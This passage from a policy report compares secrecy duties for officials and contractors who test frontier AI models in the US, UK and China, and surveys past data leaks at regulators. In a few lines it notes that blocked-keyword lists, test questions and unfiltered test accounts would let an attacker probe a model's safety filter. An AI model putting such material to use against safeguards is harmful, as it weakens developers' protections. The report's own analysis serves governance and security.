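NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes new agreements that allow CAISI to test models before release and study them afterwards. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

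The announcement does not include the agreements themselves, or the terms that matter most for secrecy. It does not reveal whether CAISI may ever hold weights, how long it may keep material, who controls the results, whether it must report a breach to the developer, or what happens if it breaks a promise. Nor does it explain which rules apply when an official from another agency joins a test. CAISI's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, gives it the task of leading unclassified evaluations, so classified tests may well involve another agency's computers and security rules. (The new name follows a wider change in federal vocabulary, which Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, describes.)

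It is also unclear how far the agreements bind anyone. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* describes them as voluntary commitments, not contracts, that companies can leave at any time. The right to leave does not rule out a binding duty of secrecy, because many confidentiality contracts let either side leave but still require both to protect existing secrets. CAISI and a developer may also have signed a separate non-disclosure agreement for a particular test.

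A written assurance of secrecy should help a developer under exemption 4 even if it is not a binding contract, because *Argus Leader* required no more than an assurance. It would be weaker support for a *Monsanto* claim, which needs a promise firm enough to rely on. A developer seeking damages for breach of contract would need a binding contract.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories including NIST can sign, would give stronger protection. The CRADA statute forbids the government to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information that a partner supplies. It also lets the laboratory protect some results of the joint research for up to five years, which would help with evaluation findings that exemption 4 might not cover. A developer negotiating with CAISI has good reason to ask for these terms.

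Developers also volunteer under some pressure. El-Mallawany recounts that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue a directive to Anthropic, which led to the worldwide suspension of its most advanced models within ninety minutes. The department later withdrew the controls. This power to restrict a model is different from a right to inspect one, and it came with no duty of secrecy towards evaluators' sources.

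### What California and New York receive

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this approach in detail. The law does not let the state demand weights, source code or access to a model.

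The state does receive three kinds of sensitive report. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the Office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Some employees can also report dangers to the state's Attorney General. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may never learn of a theft that a developer discovers before it causes such harm.

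The summaries of internal use get the most explicit protection, because the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know and protect the summaries from unauthorised access. All three kinds of report are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. This wording leaves the decision to the officials, without requiring them to ask the developer or requiring the recipient to promise secrecy.

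SB 53 sets fines of up to a million dollars per violation for large developers but no special penalty for an official who leaks a report. California's Government Code makes it a misdemeanour for a public employee to disclose confidential information for money. An official who leaked for another reason would more likely face dismissal than prosecution.

New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Like SB 53, the act requires documents and reports but does not provide for a transfer of weights. Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

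New York's general Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. This test resembles the one the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records, so a developer may need more proof than under federal law. However, the New York law expressly covers information that an agency derives from a company's submissions, which gives the state a clearer basis than federal exemption 4 for protecting an official's own analysis. State ethics law also forbids officials to disclose confidential information from their work, and those who do can be fined, suspended or removed.

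### Bills in Congress

The federal bills differ most in whether they would make voluntary access compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes furthest. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models without taking part. On request, a developer would have to provide the materials needed for the tests, which could include source code, training data and weights. The penalty for a violation would be at least a million dollars a day.

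The bill provides for classified testing, but as introduced it has no secrecy clause comparable to Article 78. The Trade Secrets Act would cover the department's employees, but not clearly most scientists at national laboratories such as Los Alamos, because private contractors run those laboratories and employ their staff. Their contracts and security clearances impose separate duties. Still, because the bill could place the country's most valuable weights in these laboratories, it should state who must keep them secret and the consequences of failing to do so.

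A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) is less intrusive. It would have the Center support the exchange of information between companies and federal agencies, and would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the Center elsewhere in the department. The word "support" does not compel companies to share information, so the government would not be entitled to model weights under that wording. The Next Web reported in May that other drafts had proposed mandatory evaluations and permanent legal authority for the Center.

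Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. According to a later Next Web article, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither provision would create a power to collect model weights. However, using private evaluators would make the contractor gap in the Trade Secrets Act more important. A bill that relies on them needs its own secrecy duty, with a penalty that applies to their employees. Otherwise, secrecy would depend on the evaluators' contracts with developers.

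None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### AISI and British secrecy law

Like CAISI, the UK's AISI has no statutory right to see a model. The government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, but these set out general areas of cooperation and are not detailed testing contracts. The terms on which AISI handles a particular model are mostly private.

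AISI is part of a government department, so its permanent staff are civil servants. Their terms of employment require them to protect official information. A civil servant who leaks a developer's secrets can expect disciplinary action and possibly dismissal, but criminal liability is harder to establish.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to civil servants and government contractors, so it covers a wider group of people than the American Trade Secrets Act. But it protects only certain categories of information, and commercial secrets are not one of them. The categories are security and intelligence, defence, international relations, information useful for committing crimes or obstructing the police, and some material from interception and other secret investigations. The Act replaced a much broader law that had covered almost all official information.

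Suppose an AISI evaluator tells a friend how many layers an unreleased model has and shares a prompt that makes it write working attack code. The layer count is valuable to competitors, but disclosing it probably falls outside the Act. Disclosing the prompt could fall within it, because the Act covers disclosures that result in an offence or are likely to. The evaluator would have a defence if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the disclosure would have that effect.

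Results that AISI receives from CAISI in confidence may also count as information from another state if their disclosure would damage British interests abroad. The maximum penalty for an unlawful disclosure is two years in prison and an unlimited fine. The Act has no general public interest defence.

Unlike the American statute, the 1989 Act also punishes some carelessness. Civil servants and contractors who fail to take reasonable care of a protected document can be imprisoned for up to three months. The offence covers only documents on the listed subjects, so it would not protect a developer's ordinary source code.

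The National Security Act 2023 fills part of the gap. It makes it an offence, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power without authorisation. An evaluator who sold weights to a foreign intelligence service could face this charge, but a sale to a London start-up would not be covered unless a foreign power was also involved.

For most commercial secrets, the developer's main protection is a civil claim for breach of confidence. The classic test comes from the 1969 case *Coco v. A. N. Clark (Engineers)*. The information must be confidential in nature, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that imposed a duty of confidence, and it must have been used without authorisation, usually to the owner's detriment. A developer that gives AISI unpublished weights for testing should easily satisfy the first two parts, even without a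 written contract.

This duty covers use as well as disclosure, and it applies to civil servants, contractors and anyone else who knows that the information is confidential. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, it therefore covers an evaluator who uses a developer's method in a new job, although this is as hard for the developer to prove as it is in the EU. A court may excuse a disclosure that serves the public interest, such as one that exposes serious danger.

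In ordinary civil cases, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 prevents a court from granting an injunction (an order to stop) against the Crown. The court can still declare a developer's rights and award damages, and ministers normally respect a declaration. But a developer that fears an imminent disclosure by AISI would prefer an injunction.

**Freedom of information.** AISI's records are open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 because AISI is part of a department that the Act covers. Section 41 exempts information that the department obtained from someone else if releasing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in releasing it. Other exemptions protect national security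 and law enforcement.

The two business exemptions divide the material much as American law does. Weights and design documents from a developer should fall under section 41. AISI's own findings generally would not, because AISI did not obtain them from anyone else. To withhold them, AISI would have to rely on section 43 or another exemption, and would often have to weigh the public interest. A developer that wants to influence that decision should ask for a right to comment before release.

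Britain could give both access and secrecy a firmer legal basis by statute. The government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill. In December Business Quarter reported, in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come first.

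The secrecy clause could be modelled on the Enterprise Act 2002, under which officials at the UK's competition regulator can go to prison for up to two years for unlawfully disclosing information they obtained about a business. If Parliament gave AISI a power to demand weights, it could attach the same offence to that power and expressly extend the offence to outside experts.

### Duties and penalties by person

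| Person | Main secrecy rules | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | Trade Secrets Act | Up to a year in prison, a fine, and removal from office |
| Contractor testing for a US agency | Contract; general laws on theft and espionage | Damages and loss of the contract; prison for theft or espionage |
| California official | SB 53; Government Code | None in SB 53; misdemeanour if they disclose for money; dismissal |
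| New York official | State ethics law | Fine, suspension or removal |
| AISI civil servant | Terms of employment; breach of confidence; Official Secrets Act for listed subjects | Dismissal; damages; up to two years in prison under the Act |
| Contractor testing for AISI | Contract; breach of confidence; Official Secrets Act for listed subjects | Damages and loss of the contract; up to two years in prison under the Act |
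| Anyone who unlawfully passes trade secrets to a foreign power | US Economic Espionage Act; UK National Security Act 2023 | Up to 15 years in prison in the US, 14 in the UK |

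## Secrecy duties in China's algorithm filing and security assessments

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must describe it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and let officials test it. In the United States and Britain, by contrast, developers negotiate access with the government. The Cyberspace Administration and other ministries issued the two sets of regulations that impose China's requirements, and each set includes a one-sentence secrecy clause. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a comprehensive AI law had been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but China had not yet enacted one.

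### Algorithm filing

The first procedure, algorithm filing, comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the rules on algorithmic recommendation that took effect on 1 March 2022. Despite their name, the rules also cover algorithms that generate content. They require a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", but define neither term. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the requirement covers every AI service open to the Chinese public, including those developed abroad.

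The company files through a national website, where it first registers with its business licence and the identity documents of its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm. It then describes the algorithm, including its data sources, model architecture, logic and safeguards, and uploads a security self-assessment and a text for publication. If the documents are complete, the national or provincial office must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. The company must report any changes within ten working days.

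The rules allow a company to file up to ten working days after its service starts, but it usually needs the filing number earlier because some app stores require one before they list a new app.

The regulator periodically releases Word documents that list each algorithm's name, category, owner, product, purpose and filing number, with a short plain-language explanation, but it does not publish the technical details. When the first 30 entries appeared in 2022, the BBC reported that China's internet giants had handed over "algorithm data". Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* argued that the companies had given officials less than the headlines suggested.

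By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations.

### Filing a generative AI service

The second procedure, the security assessment, is more intrusive. Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures, 2023) requires it, along with an algorithm filing, for generative AI services with the same two attributes. The Measures do not apply to a model that its developer does not offer to the public in China, so a company can keep a powerful model for internal use without filing it under these rules.

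An official guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet office and obtains a form.
2. It tests its own model, writes a security assessment report and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes the model or the documents and resubmits.
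4. The national office reviews the documents again, carries out its own technical review and issues a filing number.

A company that only calls someone else's filed model through an API follows a shorter procedure called registration, which ends at the local office and requires no security assessment report. If the company retrains or fine-tunes the model, it needs a full filing.

| Material | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | What the public sees |
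|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the company and responsible staff | Yes | Yes | Company name |
| Description of the data and algorithm | Yes | Yes | A short summary at most |
| Security self-assessment | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Nothing |
| Data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions | No | Yes | Nothing |
| API details and test accounts | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Weights or source code | Not listed | Not listed | Nothing |

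Some test accounts include the company's moderation filter and others don't. An account without the filter gives more access than customers have, but probably less than the "helpful-only" models that American and British evaluators have received, because the model itself has still been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

Together, the documents and accounts would still be useful to an attacker. The keyword list shows what the filter catches, the test questions show what the company has checked, and the unfiltered account lets them study the model behind the filter.

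### How officials test the models

Much of the testing takes place outside the online system. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultations and tests with local offices, and note that this offline stage has no explicit legal basis. A company therefore has no published limit to cite if an official makes an unusual request.

Practice varies by province. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a practitioners' guide by Cui, Fan and colleagues, reports that Beijing calls companies in for an in-person test before giving them the main filing form. Guangdong runs a similar preliminary test and asks for ten accounts with moderation and ten without. It also expects at least 10,000 blocked keywords across 17 risk categories, and test questions covering 31 categories. At the national stage, the regulator brings in outside experts, consults other ministries, including those for industry and public security, and tests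 the model again.

Copies of the documents therefore end up in several places. Companies generally submit stamped paper files as well as electronic ones, and Zhejiang also asks for an optical disc. If a keyword list appeared on a hacking forum, the developer would have trouble proving which office or expert had leaked it.

The test accounts are easier to trace because the model stays on computers the company controls, and the company can log each account's activity. The 2022 rules require companies to keep network logs, but the logs may also let a company read the officials' test questions.

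The current benchmark for the tests' content is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It covers the security of training data, the model and the service's protective measures, and an annex suggests assessment methods. "Security" here includes political content, since the Interim Measures require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for filing. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

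Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content and include material about their labels in their filings. In December 2025, the regulator published draft rules for human-like companion services.

The workload has also grown quickly. China had 611 filed generative AI services on 1 November 2025. A year later it had 1,245, plus 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials accepted 133 new filings in September and October 2026. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. If they are right, the regulator holds many documents that would make a leak more damaging but do not improve its oversight.

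### Whether officials can demand weights or code

Neither the 2022 rules nor the Interim Measures include model weights or source code among the materials a company must submit. The Guangzhou guide and the lists in Cui and colleagues' guide do not mention them either. In this respect, routine Chinese filing requires less than the European Commission can demand under its 2026 regulation.

The limits on inspections are less clear. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a company must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. It must also provide "necessary" technical and data support, and the 2022 rules contain a similar duty. An official could argue that inspecting the code, or even the weights, is necessary in a particular case. The company could reply that the article requires it to explain its algorithm, not to hand over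 a copy. The text does not settle the question, and it gives no procedure for storing or returning anything the company hands over.

Some companies, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights of their main models, so they have more reason to worry about leaks of their training data, unpublished methods and safeguards than about leaks of those weights.

### The two secrecy clauses

Article 29 of the 2022 rules binds the "institutions and personnel" that take part in security assessments and inspections. They must keep personal privacy, personal information and trade secrets confidential in accordance with the law, and may not "leak or illegally provide them to others". The Cyberspace Administration of China used almost the same wording in Article 19 of the Interim Measures, but added state secrets to the list.

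The clauses cover outside experts and testing companies as well as officials, which the American Trade Secrets Act generally does not. But they have several gaps:

- They mention trade secrets but, unlike Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, not other confidential business information.
- They cover assessments and inspections. An official who only processes an algorithm filing may fall outside them.
- They forbid leaks and illegal transfers, but do not expressly forbid the authority to use the information for another purpose.
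- They set no security standard, no deadline for deletion and no duty to tell a company about a leak.

The word "illegally" also leaves room for transfers that another law permits. Several ministries share responsibility for these services. Webster notes in the English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022), that the final 2022 rules gave more authorities a role than the draft had. Sharing a file among these authorities for an inspection would probably be lawful.

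State secrets differ from a company's secrets. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (2024), the State Secrets Law, defines them as matters of national security and interests that the state has classified through a legal procedure and restricted to a limited group for a limited time. A model's weights do not become a state secret just because they are valuable, but the authorities could classify a finding about a dangerous weakness, and the developer would then also have to keep it secret.

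### General laws and penalties

The penalties in both sets of rules apply to companies. Under the 2022 rules, a company that fails to file and then refuses to correct this can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Neither text sets a specific penalty for an official or expert who breaks the secrecy clause, so the consequences depend on other laws.

The Data Security Law of 2021 fills some of the gaps. It requires state bodies to keep confidential the trade secrets and "confidential business information" they learn in their work, which should cover officials who only process filings. State bodies must also collect and use data within the scope of their legal duties, set up data security systems and supervise contractors who store or process government data. If a state body fails to protect data, the officials responsible are subject to disciplinary sanctions ranging from a warning to dismissal.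 A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases.

The Cybersecurity Law also requires authorities to use information they obtain while protecting cybersecurity only for that purpose. A developer could invoke this limit if officials passed its files to a rival, but it is unclear whether reviewing a chatbot's political answers counts as protecting cybersecurity.

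The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, revised in 2025, is China's main civil law on trade secrets. Its secrecy duty for officials covers those who investigate unfair competition, so it would not normally apply to a test by the internet regulator. But its general ban on disclosing or using trade secrets in breach of a duty of confidence also applies to people and organisations that are not businesses. An outside expert who gave a developer's training method to a competitor could face a fine of up to 5 million yuan and a claim for damages. Serious cases can lead to up to ten years in prison under the Criminal Law.

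To use this law, the developer must show that it has a trade secret. *Standard for Determining the Secrecy of Algorithmic Trade Secrets* (Xiao and Peng, 2024) explains that Chinese law recognises algorithms as trade secrets, but that secrecy is hard to reconcile with rules requiring companies to disclose how their algorithms work. The complexity of algorithms also makes it hard for a court to decide which part is secret. A developer should therefore keep its public summary general and mark the secret parts of its confidential files.

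Chinese law treats carelessness more strictly when it involves state secrets. An official who negligently leaks a state secret can go to prison if the circumstances are serious. A careless leak of a company's secrets would generally be a crime only if it amounted to a serious dereliction of duty.

### Whether a company could enforce these duties

On paper, the Chinese duties resemble those elsewhere. They protect trade secrets, bind outside experts and are enforced mainly by disciplining officials. The EU's Article 78 also sets no penalty of its own, and American companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act. Routine filing does not give the regulator the weights, the most valuable asset. Foreign companies have accepted the procedure, and Cui and colleagues list services from Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo among those that have completed it.

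These duties may be hard to enforce, because a judge would need unusual independence to rule that the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, had failed to protect a company's secrets. The Administration is both a government office and the office of a Communist Party commission, and its website carries both names. The Administrative Litigation Law lets companies challenge the acts of government bodies, but courts do not normally review Party decisions. The courts also work under Party leadership, and the State Secrets Law places all secrecy work under the Party.

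Even a company with a strong case might not sue, because it needs the same regulator's approval for its next model and some local governments pay subsidies to companies that complete a filing. If it sued and won, the State Compensation Law generally covers only direct losses, which would exclude most of the value of a lost technical lead.

The sceptical reading is more convincing on enforcement, though it is not evidence that officials often leak or misuse what they receive. A developer could probably get help against an outside expert who sold its secrets, since the state has little reason to protect the expert. The developer would have far less chance of stopping the state itself from using the information, because the secrecy clauses do not clearly forbid this and the developer might never find out.

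## How confidential business information has leaked from regulators

Regulators in the United States and Europe have let company secrets leak despite legal duties to protect them. Hackers have broken into their systems, employees have taken records out of the office, and officials have published documents with the secrets still legible. None of the known cases involved a frontier model. But some happened at the European Commission, which can now demand model weights, and some of the exposed material, such as security plans and lists of weaknesses, resembles what AI developers give regulators.

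### The intrusion at the US bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises about a thousand banks. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity between a service account and staff mailboxes. A service account belongs to software rather than a person. This one had administrator privileges, so whoever controlled it could read many officials' email.

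The agency disabled the account the next day. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported that a "limited number" of accounts were affected and that there was no sign of any impact on the financial sector. On 8 April, it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, promised to fix "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" that had contributed to the breach.

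Sources differ on how long the intruder had access and to how many emails. The OCC's public notices give no start date and no count of messages. The closest thing to the agency's own account is a draft letter to Congress, which Murphy and Bleiberg describe in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year* (2025). According to the draft, the intruder had access to roughly 150,000 emails for about 21 months, from May 2023 until early 2025. In SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, four trade associations put the number at 148,000. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives June 2023 as the start date.

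The OCC's security checks did not detect the intruder. In its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025), the OCC reported that it had reached Level 4, the second-highest level, in its official security audit for the 2024 fiscal year. The intrusion was reportedly under way for that entire year. In March 2024 an outside firm also found no sign of a hidden, long-term intruder on the network in the agency's own buildings. The firm may well have been right, because the stolen emails were in Microsoft's cloud. A developer given a similar assurance should ask which systems the check covered and whether its files will stay on them.

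Investigators found no evidence that the intruder had moved from the cloud to the OCC's on-premises network. Separating the two may have limited the damage, though the intruder may have wanted only the email.

### How the banks responded

Besides financial figures, banks send the OCC descriptions of their cyber defences and assessments of their vulnerabilities, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). A hacker could use these technical documents to plan an attack on a bank. The material can also include the contents of National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for information in terrorism and espionage cases.

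Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from press reports in April. By then the OCC had told banks the names of some staff whose accounts had been hacked, but not what kinds of data the intruder had taken. On 14 April Hood wrote to the banks' chief executives, promising that the OCC would tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to it, and would help banks work out what they had sent to the affected mailboxes.

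JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Banking Dive confirmed JPMorgan's pause with a source and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had done the same. The Paypers instead reported that Bank of America had rerouted information through channels it considered more secure.

Citigroup made no change. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that an OCC enforcement order had placed it under closer supervision than its peers, while Banking Dive's source said that Citigroup had not usually emailed classified information. Both explanations may be true, because a company already in trouble with its regulator has less freedom to withhold information, and it also has less reason to if it never used the insecure channel.

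Former OCC lawyers disagreed about the banks' decision. David Weber, a professor of forensic accounting, called it a "historic" act of defiance and a sign that the agency's authority to examine banks was breaking down. Carleton Goss told Sagalow (2025), a reporter at S&P Global, that the banks' position was not "crazy", because they also owed confidentiality to other parties. The facts support Goss more than Weber, because OCC examiners working inside the banks kept their access. The banks had closed one channel for sharing information without ending supervision, although the alternatives advisers suggested (paper, flash drives or encrypted file-sharing platforms) were slower.

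The episode shows that a regulator can lose some of its access because of a leak, even when the law requires companies to cooperate. The consequences could be worse for AISI or CAISI, because a developer that lost confidence in either could stop providing models. The European Commission could fine a developer that refused, but after a serious breach the developer would have a much better argument for allowing tests only on its own computers.

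The trade associations made similar requests in their letter to the Treasury Secretary. They wanted regulators to meet the same security standards as private companies, notify companies of breaches and collect only necessary data. They also asked that companies keep control of their data, so that regulators would not gather an entire industry's secrets in one place. The associations had an interest in giving regulators less data, but the recent OCC breach supported their argument.

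The OCC reset all its credentials and hired security firms to investigate. The firms also examined BankNet, the OCC's web portal for banks, and its system for transferring large files. In February 2026 an independent researcher nonetheless found a vulnerability affecting both. The OCC fixed it the next day, took the systems offline while it checked months of logs, and concluded that only the researcher had gained access and that nobody had taken data. The OCC responded much better than it had the year before, although the flaw was in the kind of system that banks might have used instead of email.

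The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) also describes new work to bring the agency's internal controls into line with the programme it uses to examine banks' cybersecurity.

### Other intrusions

In 2016, hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the system through which companies file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They took test filings, some of which contained real earnings figures that the companies had not yet published. The SEC fixed the flaw that year but did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the information. It told the public the next month. In 2019 it sued a Ukrainian hacker and several traders, alleging that they had made at least $4.1 million by trading before 157 earnings announcements. The companies probably thought the filings were harmless because they were only tests, and an AI developer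 could make the same mistake with a trial upload to an evaluator.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's medicines regulator, announced that attackers had accessed documents about the COVID-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. It later confirmed that they had also seen material from Moderna. In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, and journalists received copies that included internal discussions of the quality of early vaccine batches. The agency found that the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Someone who stole an AI evaluation could similarly change a test result to make a model look safer or more dangerous. The developer might then have to disclose more of the real report to prove the forgery.

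The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises the rest of the US government on cyber defence, ran an online tool that chemical plants used to submit vulnerability assessments and security plans. Hackers broke into the tool on 23 January 2024 through a remote-access product made by the company Ivanti. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in that product. CISA detected the intrusion on 26 January and in June notified the people and companies affected.

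CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything. The data was encrypted and the hackers could not reach the keys, so the plans probably stayed secret. But CISA's legal authority to run the chemical security programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, and the agency still kept the plants' files online. Deleting the files or archiving them offline would have protected them better than encryption alone.

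On 24 March 2026, hackers attacked the European Commission's account with Amazon's cloud service. A spokesman confirmed the attack three days later and said it had affected part of the Commission's cloud infrastructure but not its internal systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026). The hackers may have taken internal data, and the Commission was still investigating how much. An earlier incident may have exposed details of some of its staff.

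Another attack on the Commission came in October, two months after it gained the power to demand access to AI models. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it internally four days later (Xinhua, *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October*, 2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, for more than ten days. The Commission later found that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy, its online training site (Kovacs, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, 2026).

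None of the Commission's incidents is known to have exposed material from AI developers, but they show that attackers target the Commission and sometimes get into its systems. The AI Office could still protect a model well if it kept it off the Commission's ordinary cloud and staff systems.

In June 2026 a hacker used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software to enter the systems of the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, according to *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). The association sets standards for state insurance regulators. *Terabytes of data dumped on the dark web after US insurance regulator* (Sellers, 2026) reported that terabytes of its data had appeared online. According to RAND, the largest AI models of 2024 were of a similar size, so size alone may not prevent a model's theft.

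### Leaks by insiders

In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, including KPMG. Sweet brought confidential inspection plans with him, and over the next two years he and his colleagues obtained more from people still at the PCAOB, one of whom was hoping for a job at KPMG. The plans showed which KPMG audits the inspectors would examine, so the firm could review and improve the paperwork beforehand.

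The scheme ended in early 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. KPMG dismissed several senior staff and in 2019 paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. Prosecutors won several convictions, but a federal appeals court undermined their legal basis in 2022 when it ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not "property" under the fraud laws.

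An evaluator's test questions could reach an AI developer by the same route, because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists.

In February 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), another US financial regulator, discovered that an employee had forwarded confidential records to a personal email account. The records included information about some 256,000 customers of one company and confidential supervisory information about 45 companies. The bureau told Congress in March, and the press reported the leak in April. The bureau had asked the employee, who no longer worked there, to delete the emails and confirm the deletion, but the employee had not complied. The bureau found no evidence that the records had gone any further, but it could neither delete the copies itself nor check that nobody else had them.

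In a recent case, an SEC employee was at home when she opened files on an active investigation without authorisation. She let her adult son look at them while she left the room, and he posted a screenshot on X, where it first appeared on 10 May 2025. The SEC's inspector general investigated, but federal prosecutors declined to charge either of them, according to Randall (2026), in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor*. A trade association then cited the case in its campaign to stop the SEC from collecting investors' personal data in a different system, much as the banks had used a leak to argue that their regulator should receive less information.

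The motive was career advancement in the PCAOB case and a wish to show a relative something in the SEC case. No motive has been publicly established in the CFPB case. Screening staff for foreign ties or debts would probably not have identified the SEC employee, but letting her access only the cases she was working on would have stopped her.

### Mistaken publication

In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the grocery chain Whole Foods from buying a competitor, Wild Oats. FTC lawyers filed a document in which black boxes covered Whole Foods' secrets, but the text was still in the file, so anyone could copy it and paste it into another document. The Associated Press did this and reported the contents, including plans to close Wild Oats stores and details of how Whole Foods dealt with suppliers. The court replaced the file, but the information was already public.

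The European Commission made a similar mistake in January 2021, when it published its contract for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Readers could see some of the blacked-out passages, including financial terms, in the PDF's bookmarks. The Commission was acting as a buyer, but it would face the same problem if it published a model evaluation after blacking out the instructions for defeating the model's safeguards. Officials can avoid the risk by deleting sensitive passages before they create the public file.

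### How long it took to find out

| Case | Leak began | Agency learned of it | Public disclosure or notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB inspection plans | 2015 | Early 2017 | April 2017 |
| SEC filing system | 2016 | 2016 | September 2017 |
| European Medicines Agency | Not published | Late 2020 | December 2020 |
| OCC email | May 2023, by its draft letter | February 2025 | February 2025; seriousness clear in April |
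| CFPB records | Not published | February 2023 | April 2023 |
| US chemical security tool | 23 January 2024 | 26 January 2024 | Notices to those affected in June 2024 |
| Commission's Amazon account | 24 March 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 27 March 2026 |

The two leaks that took longest to discover came to light through outsiders, Microsoft in the OCC's case and a KPMG partner in the PCAOB's. Since neither agency could have relied on its own monitoring, a developer would be safer if it could also watch for signs of a leak, which is easier when the model runs on the developer's computers.

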